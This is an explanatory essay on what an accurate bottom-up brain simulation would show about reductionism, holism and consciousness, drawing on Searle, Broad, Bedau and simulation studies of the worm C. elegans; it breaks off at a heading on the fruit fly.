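# What an accurate brain simulation would show: reductionism, holism and Searle's Chinese room

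## The question, and what its terms mean

A brain simulation is a computer program that records the state of all or part of a brain and uses that record to calculate what the brain will do next. *Brain simulation raises questions* (Medical Xpress, 2014) reported that neuroscientists already used such programs for specific systems, and that the Human Brain Project, a flagship research project of the European Union, aimed to build a much larger simulation. Philosophers care mostly about the limiting case, in which a simulation of a whole human brain, written purely in terms of its cells and how they interact, comes closer and closer to matching what the real brain does. Some people think this would show that the brain and the mind are nothing over and above the brain's parts. Others think we would learn a lot about brains from it but very little about experience.

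The first group can draw on a wider confidence in physical science. Few philosophers now accept dualism, the view that mind and body are distinct, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books. Most accept some kind of materialism, on which physical science can in principle describe everything there is. They point to the close dependence of mental processes on the nervous system, and to the success of physics and chemistry in explaining other aspects of life, from digestion to heredity. The second kind of evidence is indirect. A simulation seems to promise better evidence, because researchers could simulate the parts of the brain itself and look for anything missing.

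### The argument and Searle's replies

Put as plainly as possible, the argument from simulation runs:

1. A simulation built only from the laws of the brain's parts reproduces the brain's behaviour, and reproduces it more closely as the simulation improves.
2. So nothing beyond the parts is at work in the brain.
3. So the mind, including the way experiences feel, reduces to the parts.

The two most common objections to it come from the American philosopher John Searle (1932–2025), and both appear in Searle (1980), *Minds, Brains, and Programs*. The first is that a simulation is not the thing simulated, so a computer simulation of understanding doesn't understand anything, just as a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. The second is the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a program by hand and gives perfect answers to questions in Chinese,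 but still understands none of it. Searle concludes that running a program is not enough by itself for understanding.

These replies do not address the argument directly, because it draws a conclusion about brains and Searle was talking about computers. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He did not object to weak AI, which treats the computer as a tool for studying minds. In his presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, he took it as obvious that a digital computer can simulate the operations of the brain, in the same sense in which it can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, went further and imagined a simulation of one chemical process in the brain that was "accurate down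 to the last synapse", but this did not change his view.

So Searle gives no reason to deny that accurate simulations are possible. His replies matter for the last step, because if a computer could match everything a brain does without understanding or feeling anything, then matching what a brain does would not prove that we had accounted for understanding or feeling.

### State, rule and step

A simulation has state variables, which are the quantities the program keeps track of, and an update rule, which computes their next values from their current ones. The time step is how much simulated time passes each time the program applies the rule.

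A single model neuron is enough to see this working. The textbook version, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has one state variable, the voltage across the cell's membrane. Let it start at a resting value of −70 millivolts. A steady incoming current pushes the voltage up towards −45, but charge leaks out through the membrane, so the climb slows as the voltage rises. With a time step of one millisecond, the rule could be:

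new voltage = old voltage + 0.1 × (−45 − old voltage)

The voltage moves a tenth of the remaining distance every millisecond. When it reaches −50, the program records that the neuron has fired and resets the voltage to −70.

| Simulated time | Voltage (millivolts) |
|---|---|
| 0 ms | −70.0 |
| 1 ms | −67.5 |
| 2 ms | −65.25 |
| 3 ms | −63.2 |
| 15 ms | −50.1 |
| 16 ms | −49.6: the neuron fires, and the voltage returns to −70 |

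The voltage then climbs again, so the model fires about 62 times a second, although that figure isn't written into the rule. If a weaker current pushes the voltage only towards −55, the neuron charges up and levels off without ever firing.

The size of the time step also introduces an error. With a coarser step of five milliseconds, which moves the voltage half the remaining distance each time, the neuron first fires at 15 milliseconds. The exact solution of the equation behind the rule is 16.09 milliseconds. A step of a tenth of a millisecond gives 16.1, which is close enough for most purposes. Smaller steps bring the program's result closer to the exact solution, but they can't correct the equation if it is wrong about real neurons.

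### Accurate about what?

Accuracy is how closely the simulated values of chosen variables match the measured values, so it depends on which variables are chosen. Suppose a real cell, given the same current, also fires every 16 milliseconds. The model then matches the cell's spike times perfectly. But a real spike is a sharp rise in voltage that lasts about a millisecond and typically peaks well above zero, while the model only records the spike and resets the voltage. The model may therefore be wrong by about 80 millivolts on the voltage at the peak of the spike. It is neither right nor wrong about the cell's temperature or oxygen use, because it has no variables for them.

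A claim that a brain simulation is "99 per cent accurate" means little until someone says which variables it covers and at what level of description. A level of description is the amount of detail a description keeps. One can describe a brain atom by atom, neuron by neuron, as an algorithm, or only by the person's behaviour. A simulation can match the brain well at one level and poorly at a finer one.

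Models leave things out on purpose. Conscious Entities (2014), a philosophy blog, gives the example of a simulated trip to Paris. The simulation can get the route exactly right while the traveller stays at home, because the traveller's physical location is irrelevant to describing the route, though it is essential to visiting the city. We know which properties matter for each of those purposes, but we don't know which ones matter for consciousness. The blog argues that assuming they are the kind that computation handles begs the question. That seems right, but an opponent who assumes that the omitted properties are the important ones hasn't argued for it either.

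Anyone simulating a brain must also choose where the simulated system ends. In the work Medical Xpress described, the philosopher Kathinka Evers and the neuroscientist Yadin Dudai, both of the Human Brain Project, pointed out that real brains are inside bodies and are shaped by their owners' experiences. A program could accurately simulate an isolated brain under fixed inputs and still be badly wrong about the same brain in a person walking to work.

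The argument from simulation also requires a bottom-up simulation, one whose rules describe only the parts and their interactions, with nothing fitted to the behaviour of the whole. Suppose a modeller adjusted the model neuron's threshold of −50 and factor of 0.1 until its firing rate matched the cell's. The match would not be a discovery, because the modeller built it in. The same model neuron could still be used in a bottom-up simulation of a network, provided nobody tuned it to reproduce the network's behaviour.

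This is why Searle's easy "yes" to brain simulation gives the argument less support than it seems to. He based it on Church's thesis, which he took to imply that a digital computer can simulate anything that can be characterised precisely enough as a set of steps. But if a special law governed whole brains and someone could state it precisely, a programmer could add it to the simulation's rules. Computers could therefore simulate brains even if such laws exist, and a successful simulation would be evidence against them only if it worked without including them.

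### Reductionism and two kinds of holism

"Nothing beyond the parts" can mean several things, and an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Hand vs. Fingers* (2008) distinguishes them. He jokingly reports a discovery that your fingers, thumb and palm hold a cup, not your hand. Scientists measured the force each part exerted and found none left over for the hand. His serious point is that "the hand" and "the fingers, thumb and palm" describe the same thing. In his view, physical reality has only one level, and we use models with several because they make the calculations manageable.

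Causal reductionism is the view that the arrangement of the parts and the laws they follow determine everything the whole does. When a hand holds a cup, for example, this view implies that the forces from the fingers, thumb and palm add up to the whole force on the cup.

Causal holism, which philosophers also call strong emergence, denies this. It holds that some wholes obey laws that do not follow from the laws of their parts. If it were true of hands, careful measurement might find an extra force that appears only when fingers, thumb and palm form a hand, and that nobody could have predicted from studying them separately. The idea is silly for hands, but it is a claim about how the world behaves and would have observable consequences.

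Explanatory holism is the claim that what a whole does cannot be understood from its parts alone, even if the parts determine it. Suppose a table listed every force at every point of contact over two seconds. Someone who read only the table might have no idea that a person was lifting a cup to drink, or that the grip tightened at one moment because the cup had started to slip. A causal reductionist can accept this. An accurate simulation would not refute explanatory holism, because someone can run a program without understanding why it does what it does. Weak emergence is a related idea. It is Mark Bedau's term for features that follow from facts about the parts but can be derived only by simulation.

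The claim that nothing beyond the parts is at work in the brain should therefore be read as denying causal holism. It does not imply that neuroscientists could talk only about cells and stop mentioning memories or decisions.

### Experience, function and dependence

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how pain feels. Some writers treat them as a side problem that a science of consciousness can leave for later. Searle (1998), in *How to study consciousness scientifically*, objected that conscious states are entirely qualitative, so if you take away the qualia there is nothing left to study. He avoided the word for that reason. This report uses it because it names the part of the mind that the argument from simulation has the most trouble with.

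Functionalism is the view that what makes something a mental state is what it does in a system, not what the system is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state tends to result from bodily damage and to cause wincing, complaint and avoidance. The usual comparison is with a device such as a carburettor, which can be brass or steel as long as it does its job.

Computational functionalism makes the stronger claim that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, including experience. Searle's "strong AI" is close to this, though his 1980 paper concentrates on understanding. In his presidential address, Searle noted that we define carburettors by the physical effects they produce, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons, whereas a computer can be made of anything to which we can assign the right 0s and 1s. Someone could hold that the function of a mind, like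 that of a carburettor, consists in producing certain physical effects, and so be a functionalist without believing that a program could be enough.

The last term is supervenience. One set of facts supervenes on another when the first cannot differ unless the second does. Facts about the grip of a hand supervene on facts about the fingers, thumb and palm, because the grip cannot loosen while all of those stay exactly as they are. If the mind supervenes on the brain, two people cannot differ in what they think or feel unless their brains also differ. Supervenience does not explain why mental differences depend on brain differences in this way.

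The strength of the "cannot" also matters. In a comment beneath *Hand vs. Fingers*, someone named Richard argued that the analogy breaks down for consciousness. A world with the fingers, thumb and palm in place but no hand makes no sense, because a hand is all we mean by that arrangement, whereas a world in which the same neurons fire and nobody feels anything does seem to make sense. If so, experience might depend on neurons only through some additional law of nature. Yudkowsky answered that what a person can conceive of is a fact about that person's knowledge, just as someone who has not factored a composite number can conceive that it is prime. A simulation would not settle this disagreement, since both sides expect the neurons to fire in exactly the same way.

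### From accuracy to reduction, and from reduction to experience

The argument from simulation therefore contains two inferences. The first is from accuracy to reduction: the simulation built from the parts works, so causal holism is false of brains. This is ordinary scientific reasoning. It gets stronger as the simulation matches more variables with less fitting to data, and would get weaker if errors remained however well the parts were modelled.

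The other inference goes from reduction to experience, and a more accurate simulation would not strengthen it. We judge accuracy by comparing simulated values with measured ones. Instruments measure neural firing, chemistry, speech and movement, but no one has a measured value for how red looks. Getting from "the parts fix everything the brain does" to "qualia reduce to the parts" requires a further premise about what experience is. Functionalism would supply one, but it has to be argued for on other grounds.

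One can accept one inference and reject the other, as Searle did. He held that neurons cause consciousness from the bottom up, much as the behaviour of molecules explains why a piston is solid, and that there is nothing non-physical about it. But he rejected the kind of reduction that physicists give for heat. They define heat as the kinetic energy of molecules and set the sensation of warmth aside. With consciousness, the sensation is what is being studied, so setting it aside changes the subject. His refusal is a mild one, because he attributed the difference between heat and consciousness to how we define things, not to the facts.

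The opposite combination is also coherent, whether or not anyone holds it. A functionalist could believe that whole brains obey laws of their own, and so expect every bottom-up simulation to fail eventually, while still believing that anything that did what a brain does would have the same experiences. To such a person, the simulation's failure would refute causal reductionism but not the functionalist account of experience.

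## What a simulation built from the parts can show about the whole

C. D. Broad gave the clearest statement of causal holism in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), before the digital computer existed. He asked whether the differences between physical, chemical and living behaviour are ultimate, or whether someone who knew enough about the parts of things could work them out. He called the second view mechanism and illustrated it with a clock. Someone who has never seen a clock can still predict what one will do from a description of how its springs, wheels and pendulum fit together and some general laws of mechanics learned from other things.

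Broad called the other view emergence. In his sense, a whole's behaviour is emergent if nobody could deduce it, even in theory, from the arrangement of the parts and complete knowledge of how they behave separately or in other kinds of whole. His best examples came from chemistry. As far as anyone knew in 1925, a chemist could not work out the properties of silver chloride by studying silver, chlorine and all their other compounds, and had to examine silver chloride itself.

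Broad dismissed the "entelechy", a special ingredient that some biologists thought living things contained and dead ones lacked. Nor did he think that emergent properties are independent of the parts. Silver and chlorine in the right arrangement always give something with the properties of silver chloride, and nothing else does, so those properties supervene on the parts. But he doubted that the law connecting the parts to those properties is a special case of a more general law. It might apply only to silver chloride. Broad called laws of this type trans-ordinal, because they connect one order of complexity with the next. He thought they were as respectable as any other laws, though scientists can discover one only after they have an example of the whole to study.

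### The archangel and the smell of ammonia

To keep practical difficulties out of the argument, Broad imagined a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and see the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. If chemistry is emergent, even the archangel can't predict the properties of silver chloride without having observed some. If chemistry is mechanistic, he can predict, for example, that nitrogen and hydrogen combine when an electric discharge passes through them, that the product has three hydrogen atoms for each nitrogen atom, and that it is a gas that dissolves readily in water.

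But according to Broad, he could not predict what ammonia smells like. He could work out at most that certain changes would take place in the lining of the nose, the olfactory nerves and so on. He would not know that a smell accompanies those changes, let alone which smell, unless someone told him or he had smelled ammonia himself.

Broad thought that the behaviour of chemical compounds might or might not be deducible from their parts, since a law that seems special to chemistry may only reflect our ignorance of small-scale structure or our weakness at mathematics. He did not think such discoveries could help us deduce what something smells like, because an archangel who learned more about structure would only know more about the nose. A functionalist would reply that an archangel who has traced all the causes and effects has left nothing out.

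### What happened to the chemical cases

Brian McLaughlin (1992), in *The Rise and Fall of British Emergentism*, placed Broad in a tradition that began with John Stuart Mill's *System of Logic* in 1843. As McLaughlin interpreted them, the British emergentists believed in configurational forces, which act only when matter is arranged in certain ways and which add to the fundamental forces of physics. He thought this was a claim about nature that the scientific evidence counted against, not a philosophical mistake.

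In 1927, two years after Broad's book, the physicists Walter Heitler and Fritz London used quantum mechanics to calculate why two hydrogen atoms bind together. The electrons and nuclei obey the same equation in the molecule as in separate atoms, and the solution has a lower energy when the atoms are close together. The calculation needed no special force for molecules. Chemists still had to study most compounds in the laboratory, but they no longer had much reason to think that each compound had a basic law of its own.

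Historians disagree about how much this mattered at the time. *The Rise and Fall of a Myth about British Emergentism* (Hilbert and Sartenaer, 2025) offers evidence against McLaughlin's claim that quantum mechanics, not philosophical criticism, ended the movement. Whatever made people give up the view, the success of quantum mechanics was good evidence against configurational forces in chemistry.

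It did not settle everything about molecules, though. Scerri (2024), in *A Commentary on Robin Hendry's Views on Molecular Structure*, describes a long-standing problem. Compounds with the same formula but different structures share the same Hamiltonian, the expression for a system's total energy from which physicists calculate its possible states. Broad happened to mention two such compounds, acetone and propionaldehyde, which both contain three carbon atoms, six hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom. An equation for those nuclei and electrons alone doesn't determine which compound they form, so in practice chemists supply the rough positions of the nuclei and calculate from there.

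This doesn't obviously save Broad's view, because his definition allows a mechanist to know how the parts fit together. But it does limit what the mechanist has shown. The chemist has explained what acetone does given its structure, but not why its atoms have that structure. Someone who simulates a brain is in the same position, because the program starts from a wiring diagram that the programmer did not derive.

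Quantum mechanics improves the account that Broad's archangel can give of what ammonia does in the nose, but the archangel still cannot calculate what ammonia smells like.

McLaughlin thought emergentism was coherent but currently had no evidence in its favour. *The philosophical complaint against emergence* tentatively agrees that it is coherent, but finds no proof in either Broad or McLaughlin that emergence is really possible, rather than merely free of contradiction. If emergence is really possible, whether brains have laws of their own is a question for experiment.

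### Deriving the test

Broad's simplest example, two taps running into one tank, shows what the experiment would look for. If each tap alone delivers 10 litres a minute, the obvious prediction is 20 with both open. Broad pointed out that this prediction depends on a law of composition, a rule for combining the separate effects, as well as on the two measurements. We overlook that premise only because it is so familiar.

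Now suppose the tank gains 17 litres a minute. A reductionist would look for a detail the prediction left out, and might find that the taps share a pipe, so that opening one lowers the pressure at the other. If a plumber adds the pressure to the calculation, using rules learned from other pipes, and predicts 17.1 litres, nothing remains to explain, because the meter is only accurate to 0.2. A holist about taps would expect the prediction to stay about three litres too high, however well the plumber described the pipe.

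The same reasoning applies to a bottom-up simulation of a brain. If causal reductionism is true, adding correct detail about the parts should shrink the simulation's error until only measurement noise is left. If causal holism is true, the error should stop shrinking while it is still larger than measurement noise, because the simulation's rules omit a law that operates in the brain.

In practice, neither side can be certain of its prediction. A simulation could fail even if reductionism is true, because the modellers forgot a hormone or got a cell type wrong. It could also succeed even if holism is true, because the special law has small effects or shows up only in situations nobody tested. The result is therefore probabilistic evidence, which Bayes' rule can weigh. Under this rule, the odds on a hypothesis after seeing the evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by how many times as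 probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the rival is true.

The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose someone starts with even odds between causal reductionism and causal holism, and thinks the simulation has a 0.8 chance of success if reductionism is true and a 0.2 chance if holism is. The ratio of these chances is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, so a success moves the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of reductionism. But if the modellers had tuned some of the parameters until the simulated brain behaved like the real one, a holist would also expect a good match, perhaps with a probability of 0.7. The ratio would then be 0.8 ÷ 0.7, and a success would move the odds only to about 1.14 to 1.

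| | Chance of success if reductionism is true | Chance of success if holism is true | Probability of reductionism after a success | Probability of reductionism after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tuning on the whole | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| Parameters tuned on the whole | 0.8 | 0.7 | 53% | 40% |

It would take eleven independent successes of the tuned kind to outweigh one of the untuned kind. Matching the same firing rates in the same animal for another afternoon adds almost no evidence, because anyone who has seen the first match expects the second. A simulation gains more support from getting something new right, such as the effect of a drug that the modellers didn't use in building it.

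The conclusion also depends on how likely a person thought reductionism was beforehand. Someone who gave it a 10 per cent chance would move to about 31 per cent if an untuned simulation succeeded, and could reasonably remain a holist while admitting that the result supported reductionism.

For Broad's claim about smell, the result of this calculation depends on whether smells are supposed to affect brain activity. Suppose someone thinks that smells arise from brain activity by a special law but have no effect on it. That person expects the neurons to do exactly what a reductionist expects, so the ratio is 1 and a success gives no reason to favour either view. Someone who thinks that smells also affect the neurons, making them fire when physics alone would not, expects a remainder, and an accurate simulation would count against that view.

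### Chaos, coarse models and interaction terms

The test needs some care, because a simulation's errors can stay large for reasons unrelated to holism. The best known is chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow until they are as large as the system allows. If errors in a simulated brain doubled every 10 milliseconds, an error of one part in a million would reach full size after 20 doublings, or a fifth of a second. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would delay this by only ten doublings, or a tenth of a second.

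Perfect measurements wouldn't solve this problem either. Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, notes that ordinary computers store between seven and sixteen decimal digits. At the same rate of doubling, a rounding error in the sixteenth digit dominates the simulation in about half a second. So a reductionist should not promise that error will shrink to noise over any length of time. A fair test would compare the simulation with the brain over short stretches, restarting the program from fresh measurements, or compare statistics such as average firing rates. Chaotic errors start small and grow in different directions from one run to the next, whereas a missing law should push the results the same way whenever that law applies.

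A coarse model can forecast better than a fine one when the parts are measured imprecisely. Suppose a hundred cells each contribute to a total, such as the current through a patch of tissue. One experimenter measures the total directly, to within 5 units. Another measures each cell to within 1 unit and adds up the results. If the errors are independent, the error in the sum grows with the square root of the number of cells, so the second experimenter is typically out by 10 units, twice as much as the first, even though the total is just the sum of the cells. Measuring each cell to within 0.1 units would reduce that error to 1 unit, and the detailed method would be more accurate. Adding detail can therefore make a simulation less accurate at first. A successful coarse model is not enough to establish a law of the whole, and the reductionist's prediction applies only if the measurements of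 the parts improve along with the detail.

The hardest complication is that a simulated network needs a rule for how one neuron affects the next, and a holist might say that this is already a fact about a whole, namely the pair. On this view, the programmer built holism into the simulation without recognizing it.

Broad saw that the same facts can be described in two ways. We can say that silver has a "latent" property that appears only in the presence of chlorine, or that silver and chlorine obey an additional law when they combine. He thought the choice made little practical difference. But reductionists could use the first description to account for anything a whole-brain simulation failed to reproduce, by saying that neurons have a latent property that appears only in whole brains. If they may do this, and holists may count every interaction between parts as support for holism, no experiment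 can count against either view.

Broad's definition of mechanism suggests how to tell a law of the parts from a law of the whole. It lets the mechanist use what we know about the parts in isolation "or in other wholes of a simpler kind". A rule for how synapses work is therefore a law of the parts, in the sense that the argument needs, if the modellers learned it from pairs of cells and small pieces of tissue and it works unchanged in the whole brain. If they can find the rule only by fitting it to the whole brain, it is a law of the whole. Both sides could agree on this test before anyone runs the program.

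A simulation therefore tests for new laws only above the level at which the modellers took their measurements. If they learned their rules from circuits of a thousand cells, a success would suggest that no new law starts to apply between a thousand cells and a whole brain. It would not show whether one starts to apply between a single cell and a thousand.

### Weak emergence

Even if a simulation passes this test, *Weak Emergence* (Mark Bedau, 1997) gives a reason to doubt that we could explain the brain by its parts, the way we explain a clock. Bedau, a philosopher, wanted a notion of emergence that scientists could use. He found strong emergence logically possible but "uncomfortably like magic". He also complained that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, most of them then about twenty-five years old.

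His alternative starts from a system with a rule for how its parts change. A feature of the whole is weakly emergent if one can derive it from that rule and the outside conditions, but only by simulation, that is, by applying the rule step by step to see whether the feature appears. In a closed, deterministic system, the outside conditions are just the starting state.

Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, later restated the definition and compared it with a less demanding idea, by which a circle's shape is emergent because none of its points has a shape. But anyone who knows that all the points are the same distance from a centre can see at once that they form a circle. Weak emergence requires a feature that nobody could derive so easily.

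His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. It takes place on an endless grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals. At each step, a living cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and otherwise dies. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive.

Some patterns are easy to predict. In a vertical line of three living cells, the top and bottom cells have one living neighbour each, so they die. The middle cell has two and survives. The dead cells to its left and right each touch all three living cells, so they come alive. The line is now horizontal, and by the same reasoning it will be vertical again after the next step. We can therefore work out what this pattern will look like after a million steps without running the program.

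The R pentomino has only two more cells. Here are its first three steps, with living cells marked #:

```
start      step 1     step 2     step 3

. . . .    . . . .    . . # .    . # # .
. . # #    . # # #    . # # .    . # # #
. # # .    . # . .    # . . #    # . . #
. . # .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # .
```

In the first step, the cell in the middle of the pattern dies because it has four living neighbours. The other four survive and two dead cells come alive, which makes six. The next two steps give seven cells and then nine. The pattern then spreads irregularly and produces gliders, groups of five cells that travel diagonally across the grid. As far as Bedau knew, the only way to find out whether the pattern would grow for ever was to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps, and apart from the gliders that have escaped, what remains fits in a region of 51 by 109 cells.

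Causal reductionism is true of the Game of Life by construction, since everything in it happens through the rule for single cells. The end of the R pentomino's growth is still weakly emergent if Bedau is right that there is no shortcut to predicting it. He argued that even a "supercalculator", enormously faster than any human, would have to go through the steps. It would reach the answer because it has every law it needs. In an emergent chemistry, Broad's archangel lacks a law he needs, so he could calculate for ever without deducing the properties of silver chloride.

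The Game of Life also shows how a whole can appear to control its parts when no extra law is at work. Bedau described a glider gun, a large pattern that produces a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path is alive for four steps as each glider passes, then dead for 42 until the next one arrives. A program that contains only the rule for single cells reproduces this rhythm exactly, even though it is natural to say that the gun causes it. If someone claims that a thought or a brain-wide rhythm controls individual neurons, a bottom-up simulation can test whether it does so in any stronger sense than the gun controls the cell.

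### Objections to defining emergence by simulation

One objection is that we can hardly ever prove that no shortcut exists. Bedau admitted that he knew of no proof for the R pentomino, but replied that a claim can have good evidence without a proof, and that people who have watched many such patterns have that evidence. This seems fair, although someone might still find a formula for any particular example. Bedau would then say that the feature had never been weakly emergent.

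Another complaint is that the definition is too broad. A knife's ability to slice bread may well be weakly emergent relative to its molecules, but nobody considers that a deep example. Bedau accepted this, and thought that weak emergence was the norm in nature and that the scientific task was to find the interesting cases.

The line between simulating and reasoning is also less clear than the definition requires. Running the R pentomino for 1,103 steps shows what the pattern looks like at step 1,103, but it can't show that the pattern never grows again, because that is a claim about infinitely many later steps. We know this because we recognise what is left as blocks that never change, lines that flip back and forth, and gliders that have gone too far away to hit anything, and we can prove what each of these will do. So Bedau's own example is part simulation and part proof. He could reply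 that the proof was no use until the simulation had run, but that would weaken "derivable only by simulation" to derivable only with the help of simulation.

The most detailed criticism concerns computational irreducibility, a term that Bedau took from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. A process is computationally irreducible if no method reaches its outcome in essentially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The growth of bacteria that divide once per generation is reducible. One bacterium becomes 1,024 after ten generations. A program that adds each new bacterium individually does 1,023 additions. A program that doubles the total each generation needs ten steps, and one that calculates 2¹⁰ by repeated squaring needs only four multiplications. If the R pentomino is irreducible, no program like the second or third exists for it.

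Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that irreducibility guarantees much less than Wolfram and Bedau thought, whichever way one makes the idea precise. They took it to guarantee that nobody could predict such a process without simulating it. One way of making it precise uses the fact that patterns in the Game of Life can act as a general-purpose computer. Alan Turing's work on computation then implies that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will settle down. But there could still be many procedures that each work for a large group of patterns. Another way compares how the running time of different methods grows as the task gets longer. These comparisons only guarantee anything for extremely long runs, and over a short run a method that is slower in the long term may well be faster.

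Bedau's argument also depends on how exact a prediction has to be. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who merged neighbouring cells of irreducible automata into larger blocks and found that the resulting coarser patterns could follow simpler rules with predictable results. He concludes that irreducibility rules out only perfect prediction, which no science achieves anyway. This leaves Bedau with a dilemma. If a feature is emergent whenever nobody can predict it perfectly without simulation, then everything in nature is emergent, but if good approximate predictions count, irreducibility no longer shows that any feature is emergent.

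Bedau had already said that weak emergence comes in degrees, but irreducibility as Tabatabaei Ghomi describes it does not. The philosopher Paul Hovda tried to measure emergence by the amount of computation a feature requires, and found that the result depends partly on the formal language one uses and on how one counts the steps.

These objections seem to succeed against the idea that weak emergence is a sharp natural category. They do much less to support explaining brains entirely in terms of cells. If a good approximate shortcut to a brain's behaviour exists, it would work as Israeli and Goldenfeld's does, by ignoring most of the detail and following a higher-level pattern. Such a shortcut would support the view that we need higher-level patterns to understand brains.

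### Prediction and understanding

A successful simulation in the Bayesian test is not evidence against explanatory holism. An explanatory holist who accepts that the parts determine the whole gives the simulation the same 0.8 chance of success as any other causal reductionist, so success is evidence only against the belief that brains follow special laws.

There are also reasons to think explanatory holism is true of brains. Bedau observed that a derivation by simulation can be too long and shapeless for a person to follow, and that its many accidental details can hide a simpler explanation. A complete record of a simulated brain would be like the earlier table of forces on a cup, but with billions of entries.

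Bedau thought that for a being with a better memory than ours, the record of what each cell did would sometimes be explanation enough. If an irregular pattern in the Game of Life happens to send out six evenly spaced gliders in a row, there is nothing to add to that record. But a glider gun can produce the same six gliders, and then the record leaves out that the gun would have produced the same stream even if its first six gliders had collided with something, and that many other arrangements of cells would have produced it too.

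His everyday example is a transport strike that makes a whole office late for work. One could explain each person's lateness by tracing the cars that were in the way. But everyone would still have been late if different cars had been on the road, because the strike had pushed the density of traffic above the level at which it jams. A person who knows about the density can say what would have prevented the jam, while someone who knows only the histories of the cars would at least have to work out what else could have happened.

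A reductionist might answer that this last step is what a simulation is for. Researchers could run the program a thousand times with different cars, see that the jam forms whenever the density is high enough, and so learn the rule about density from the parts. This is partly right, and Bedau himself described people learning the general laws of cellular automata in this way. However, somebody still has to think of measuring density, and the resulting rule is about traffic and would be useful to a person who knew nothing about the individual cars.

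The same would be true of a simulated brain. Neuroscientists could stop it, copy it, damage one region and run it again, none of which they can do with a living person. They would probably learn a great deal, but they would do so by experimenting on the simulation and finding concepts to describe the results, which is how they study real brains now.

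## What simulations of real nervous systems have shown

Nobody has built a bottom-up simulation of a whole human brain. The evidence so far comes from much smaller nervous systems and parts of larger ones. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed most of it in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. They call a model an emulation only if it produces the right outputs by reproducing the brain's internal causes at a chosen level of detail, which is roughly what the argument from simulation requires. Two of the five reviewers, Philip Shiu and Anton Arkhipov, helped build models described below.

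To check such a model, researchers need a record of what the real neurons do, and existing records are incomplete. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no method has yet recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once while telling them apart. The most complete recordings cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the neurons in the worm *C. elegans*, and most of these recordings are too slow to detect individual spikes.

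### The worm

The worm *C. elegans* is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons by the usual count. In 1986 biologists published a wiring diagram they had pieced together from five worms. It showed roughly 5,000 chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance that acts on the next, and 600 gap junctions, where current passes directly between cells. The diagram was seriously incomplete among the neurons of the ventral cord, and *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) addressed this with new electron microscopy.

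A wiring diagram doesn't give the strength of a connection, or even whether it excites or inhibits the next cell. Researchers have also measured the electrical properties of only a few of the worm's neurons. OpenWorm, a collaborative project that began in 2011, inferred many of the missing values from other species. Its simulated worm can crawl, but in the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, signals run only from the neurons to the body, so the worm can't sense the effects of its own movements.

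BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, closes that loop. It has 136 detailed neurons, and its builders checked five of them against recordings from real cells. They used an optimisation procedure to adjust the synapses until the simulated network behaved like the recorded one. The correlations between pairs of neurons had a mean squared error of 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since the modellers tuned the network to data of this kind, the match mostly reflects how well the tuning worked. The simulated worm also crawls towards an attractive chemical in a realistic zigzag.

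In *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022) tested the wiring diagram more directly. They used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head one at a time, and tracked the activity of the other neurons by their calcium levels. Using 113 worms, they covered 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of the pairs in the head. They then simulated the same experiment, taking the strength of each connection from the wiring diagram, its sign from gene expression and its timing from common assumptions.

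The pairs that the simulation picked out as connected did tend to show larger responses, but it predicted the size of each response very poorly. Its R², the usual measure of agreement, was below 0, where 1 is a perfect score. This means its predictions were worse than giving every pair the same average response.

Randi and colleagues then fitted the strengths and signs of the existing connections to the measurements, without adding new connections. The agreement improved but was still poor, even though this kind of tuning should make a match easy. This failure is more informative than the first, because it suggests that the simulation was missing something and didn't just have the wrong numbers. The poor match may be partly due to the fitting, which treated the network as simpler than it is.

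Neuropeptides were one thing missing from the simulation. Neurons release these small protein-like molecules into the surrounding fluid, where they drift and act on any cell with the right receptor, even if no synapse connects the two cells. To reduce these signals in the worm, the researchers repeated the experiment on 18 mutants that cannot properly release the packets that carry neuropeptides. The simulation matched the mutants better than it matched normal worms, though still not well.

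The wiring diagram misses signals from a neuron called RID. RID has few outgoing connections, all weak, and the simulation predicted that three types of neuron would barely respond to it. All three responded strongly in normal worms but weakly or not at all in the mutants, and all three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. Across the whole head, 1,314 pairs of neurons passed a strict test for a reliable response in normal worms, and 53 of these passed an equally strict test for having no response in the mutants. Randi and colleagues regard 53 as a minimum, since many pairs probably communicate through both the wiring and neuropeptides.

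The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did. The researchers measured them in intact worms, so each response includes the effects of every route a signal can take through the network. By the test that Broad's definition suggested, the responses are therefore facts about the worm's whole head rather than about pairs of cells. Using them makes a simulation more accurate but weakens the support it gives to reductionism. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses the same atlas to fit the readout of a wiring-based worm model and to judge the model, which limits what a good match could show.

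### The fruit fly

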